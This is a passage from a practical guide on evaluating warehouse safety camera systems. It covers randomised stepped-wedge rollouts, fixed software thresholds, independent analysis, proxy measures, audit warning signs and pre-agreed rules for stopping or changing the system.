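The cameras should go to warehouses chosen by coin toss or random-number generator. If head office chooses, it will probably start with the warehouses that have just had a terrible year, and injuries there would tend to fall anyway.

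Many companies can't install cameras everywhere at once, but they can draw lots for the order and run the rollout as an experiment, known as a stepped-wedge trial. All the sites begin without the system and switch over in turn. In any month, the company can compare sites that have it with sites still waiting, so an industry-wide fall in injuries won't look like an effect of the cameras. In 2025, for instance, the injury rate in American warehousing fell from 4.6 to 4.4, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

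Setting up the cameras takes time, and this weakens the trial. The statisticians Watson and Hooper (2025), in *Grand rounds in methodology*, give an example in which a stepped-wedge trial has 80% power. Adding a set-up period at each site cuts this to 66%, and a longer one cuts it to 49%, because there are fewer periods in which some sites have the new system and others don't. They recover nearly all the lost power by having one group use the system throughout and another go without it until the end. For the warehouses, the plan could be:

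| Warehouses | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras |
| Group B | None | Set-up | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras |
| Group C | None | None | None | Set-up | Cameras |
| Group D | None | None | None | None | None |

This plan suits an undecided company better than the classic stepped wedge, which puts cameras at every site before anyone has analysed the results. Under this plan, group D gets cameras only if they prove worthwhile. Watson and Hooper point out that where a trial promises everyone the new treatment as an incentive to take part, a simpler trial can do the same by offering it to the comparison group at the end.

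Randomising the order in which sites start helps less when there are only a few sites. *A hybrid implementation-effectiveness study of a school-based intervention for promoting health* describes a plan for a trial in nine schools. The researchers decided that randomising the order would add little statistically, so they chose it for practical reasons and accepted weaker conclusions about cause. An employer with four warehouses should still draw lots, because it is easy and stops anyone from choosing the site with the worst recent year to go first.

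The comparison sites have no cameras to record events, so the company can compare injuries but not near misses. In the NIOSH trial, the control vehicles also had cameras, which solved this problem but made it impossible to test the effect of the cameras themselves. The warehouses could instead use a temporary camera at each comparison corner for two weeks every quarter, with faces blurred and no alerts or coaching.

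### Keeping the software constant

The company needs to settle its detection thresholds before the trial starts. J. J. Keller's *Dashcam implementation*, trade guidance for American trucking companies, suggests a pilot of two to three months, with feedback from drivers and the union, to decide which triggers to keep. A short pilot suits this purpose because a few weeks of video are enough to show that a rule flags every driver who passes a parked lorry. The company should leave the pilot's events out of the trial's results.

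After that, the thresholds should stay fixed until the trial ends. The contract should require the vendor to announce every software update and to delay any that would change what the system detects. If an update can't wait, the company can run both versions on the same two weeks of video. If the old version detects 100 events and the new one detects 70, the update alone has lowered the count by 30%.

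### Analysing and publishing the results

Someone other than the vendor should analyse the data, such as a university researcher whom management and the union both accept. The company can label the groups 1 and 2 and reveal which had cameras only after the analysis is finished. The person who decides whether an injury is recordable shouldn't know the group either, if possible, and their bonus shouldn't depend on that decision.

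The analyst should count every warehouse in the group it was randomly assigned to. A site assigned cameras stays in the camera group even if its manager switches them off after a month. Otherwise, drop-outs could make the cameras look more effective than they are.

Workers should get the result whatever it is. A one-page notice could give the injuries and hours worked in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups, the share of flags that were false, the number of people disciplined and the hazards fixed. At small sites, the company should combine some figures so that nobody can identify an injured colleague. It must secure the right to publish before it signs the contract, because a vendor has little reason to agree after a bad result.

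### What one warehouse can learn

A company with one warehouse can't find out whether cameras cut injuries by 20%. But it can plot its injuries month by month over several years to see whether they were already falling and whether the cameras were installed after an unusual peak. *Evaluating service delivery interventions to enhance patient safety*, a paper on healthcare, recommends this approach over a simple before-and-after comparison. A warehouse that averages 22.5 injuries a year will have none in about 15% of months by chance, so one month without injuries after installation is weak evidence that the cameras work.

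A single warehouse can test an extravagant claim, however. If cameras cut injuries by 77%, as Voxel reports in a customer story about another warehouse, the expected number of injuries would fall from 22.5 to about five. The chance of recording 12 or more would then be below 1%. If the warehouse records 15, it can be fairly sure it did not get the advertised result.

The company can also run a good experiment on near misses. It chooses 12 of the next 24 weeks at random, turns the proximity alarm on only in those weeks, and keeps the camera at the corner recording throughout. At about 20 near misses a week, there would be about 240 in the weeks without the alarm. If the alarm prevented 30% of near misses, there would be about 168 in the other weeks, a difference that chance alone would rarely cause. Near misses tend to come in clusters, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than if they were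 independent. People may also stay careful in the weeks without the alarm, which would make it seem less effective than it is. Any barrier and speed limit should stay in place throughout.

Within a few months, an employer can find out from a trial at one site how many flags are false, how fast managers fix hazards, whether workers trust the system and whether supervisors have time for the coaching. The employer may reasonably reject the system because of these findings, even without knowing its effect on injuries.

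Smaller employers would have to pool their data to learn how cameras affect injuries. An insurer, trade association or regulator could organise this by getting 80 warehouses to use the same definitions and choosing at random which ones get cameras first.

### Using proxy measures without being misled

Most employers will have to rely partly on proxy measures such as event counts, which should be divided by the amount of activity being monitored. The forklift corner had 200 events in March and 80 in June, a fall of 60%, but if forklifts made 10,000 trips past it in March and 4,000 in June, there were two events per 100 trips in both months.

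The company also has to check what the software misses. Someone can watch a random sample of unflagged clips, preferably without knowing how the software classified them. If a sample of 300 clips contains no unsafe acts, up to about 1% of all unflagged clips could still contain one. At a warehouse with 10,000 lifts a day, the software could therefore be missing nearly 100 unsafe lifts every day.

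It takes longer to find out whether the proxy is related to injuries. A company with many warehouses can start by checking whether those with more near misses per trip also have more forklift injuries. That correlation isn't enough, because busy, badly designed warehouses may have more of both. A better check is whether injuries later fall most at the warehouses where near misses fall most, though this also needs a lot of data. Lloyd's Register Foundation warned that an evaluation may be impossible where employers haven't recorded injuries adequately over time, so a company needs to be keeping good injury records years before it installs the cameras.

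Until an employer has validated its proxy, it should choose one close to the injury. A forklift braking hard to avoid someone is closer to a collision than one passing two metres away, and both are much closer than a missing high-visibility vest. A combined "safety score" is the worst choice, because more people wearing vests can improve the score even while near misses increase.

The company should count the hazards it removes as well as the people it coaches. For each cluster of events, a simple record would show the date the cluster appeared, what the company did and when, and the number of events per 100 trips three months later. A hazard counts as removed only if the events stay down. If a warehouse reports 140 coaching sessions and two physical changes in six months, its manager may be using the cameras mainly to correct people, and should have to explain why the other clusters had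 no physical remedy.

*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a way to measure safety without waiting for injuries. An assessor looks for hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure someone, then records what share of them have a control that works even if a worker makes a mistake. If a warehouse has 20 places where people cross forklift routes and 12 have barriers or gates, it scores 60%. A manager could raise the score by adding a barrier at another crossing, but not just by coaching workers, reminding them to look both ways or changing an alert threshold. The score is still a proxy, and it depends on assessors spotting the hazards.

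### Signs of trouble

An audit should start about three months after installation and continue for as long as the system runs. The auditor needs the injury log, the event log, the settings history and the disciplinary records. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries fall but severe ones don't | Workers are hiding minor injuries, or the system targets minor hazards | Clinic records, and which kinds of injury fell |
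| Clinic visits exceed logged injuries by more than before | Under-reporting, or more visits for first aid | A sample of visits against the log |
| Covered or misaligned cameras | Distrust, or stock piled in front of the lens | Hours of clear view, and what workers say |
| Alerts fall after a threshold changes | The software changed and the behaviour didn't | Old and new settings on the same video |
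| Discipline rises | Function creep, or a newly visible serious risk | Who received warnings, for what, and what prompted them |
| Work rates rise | Managers are using the data to speed up work | Targets, staffing and injuries per hour |

Days away from work are a poor way to separate minor injuries from severe ones, because a manager can bring someone with a broken wrist back to sit at a desk, and the case then counts as restricted duty. Among American couriers, cases of restricted duty or job transfer rose by 47.5% in 2025 while total cases rose by 11.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That doesn't show that anyone manipulated the records, but it is a reason to count fractures, amputations and hospital admissions instead, since a manager can't easily reclassify those. One site will have very few of them, so the auditor should look at several years or several sites.

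Clinic visits for injuries will normally exceed logged injuries, because many injuries need only first aid, so the auditor should look for a change in the ratio. Suppose a warehouse had 60 injury visits and 24 logged injuries in the year before the cameras, then 58 visits and 14 logged injuries in the year after. Logged injuries fell by 42%, but almost as many people needed treatment. The clinic can supply totals without names. With the workers' permission, an outside reviewer could then compare a sample of the clinic's records with the log. Workers who avoid the company clinic will be missing from both sets of figures, so an anonymous survey should also ask whether anyone has hidden an injury.

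If a camera has been covered for part of a trial, the auditor should divide the event count by the hours with a clear view. Suppose events fall from 200 to 150 a month, but the hours with a clear view fall from 700 to 500. The rate has risen slightly, from 0.29 to 0.30 events an hour. The auditor should also ask why someone covered the camera before anyone is disciplined, even though discipline may get it uncovered. The camera may overlook the place where people take their breaks.

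Several signs together are more convincing than one. If alerts, reported minor injuries and hazard reports all fall while clinic visits stay the same, workers have probably learned not to report problems. If alerts and clinic visits both fall while the system's settings and the number of hazard reports stay the same, the system may well be working.

### Rules for changing or stopping the system

Management and worker representatives should agree before installation on what would make them change or stop the system. By the end of the trial, the company will have paid for the cameras, and a senior manager will probably have praised them publicly. Applying a rule they have already agreed on will be easier than arguing then about whether the money was wasted.

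A company should need less proof to stop a trial for harm than to declare it a success. If an alarm startles a forklift driver into a collision, the company should switch that alarm off the same day and investigate, without waiting for statistical significance. It should wait until the planned analysis date to claim a benefit, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. If the cameras did nothing and the company tested the injury figures five times during the trial, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would rise from 5% to about 14%.

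The thresholds below are judgements, since no research establishes the right ones, and each workplace should set its own:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The system contributes to an injury | Switches off that function until an investigation ends |
| More than half of a random sample of flags are false | Stops attaching names to those flags until the rule is fixed |
| Someone uses footage outside the agreed purpose | Suspends that person's access and tells the joint committee |
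| Ten events in a month at one place | Looks for a physical fix within 30 days, before coaching anyone |
| Output per hour rises by 5% without agreement | Restores the old targets and checks injuries per hour |
| Logged injuries fall but clinic visits don't | Stops claiming a benefit and audits the log |
| A physical change removes the hazard | Takes the camera down, or moves it |

The last rule is easy to forget. The camera at the forklift corner is no longer needed once a barrier and a new delivery schedule have fixed the problem there and a few months of counts confirm it.

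The agreement should also have an end date, perhaps 18 months after installation, when the cameras come down unless both sides agree to renew. Anyone who wants to keep them then has to make the case. A single site is likely to produce an inconclusive result, and the plan should include what to do if that happens. If the system led to physical repairs, few false flags and no rise in discipline, the two sides might renew it for another year because of the repairs. If it led mostly to coaching and complaints, the company should spend the money on the rival control it named at the start.
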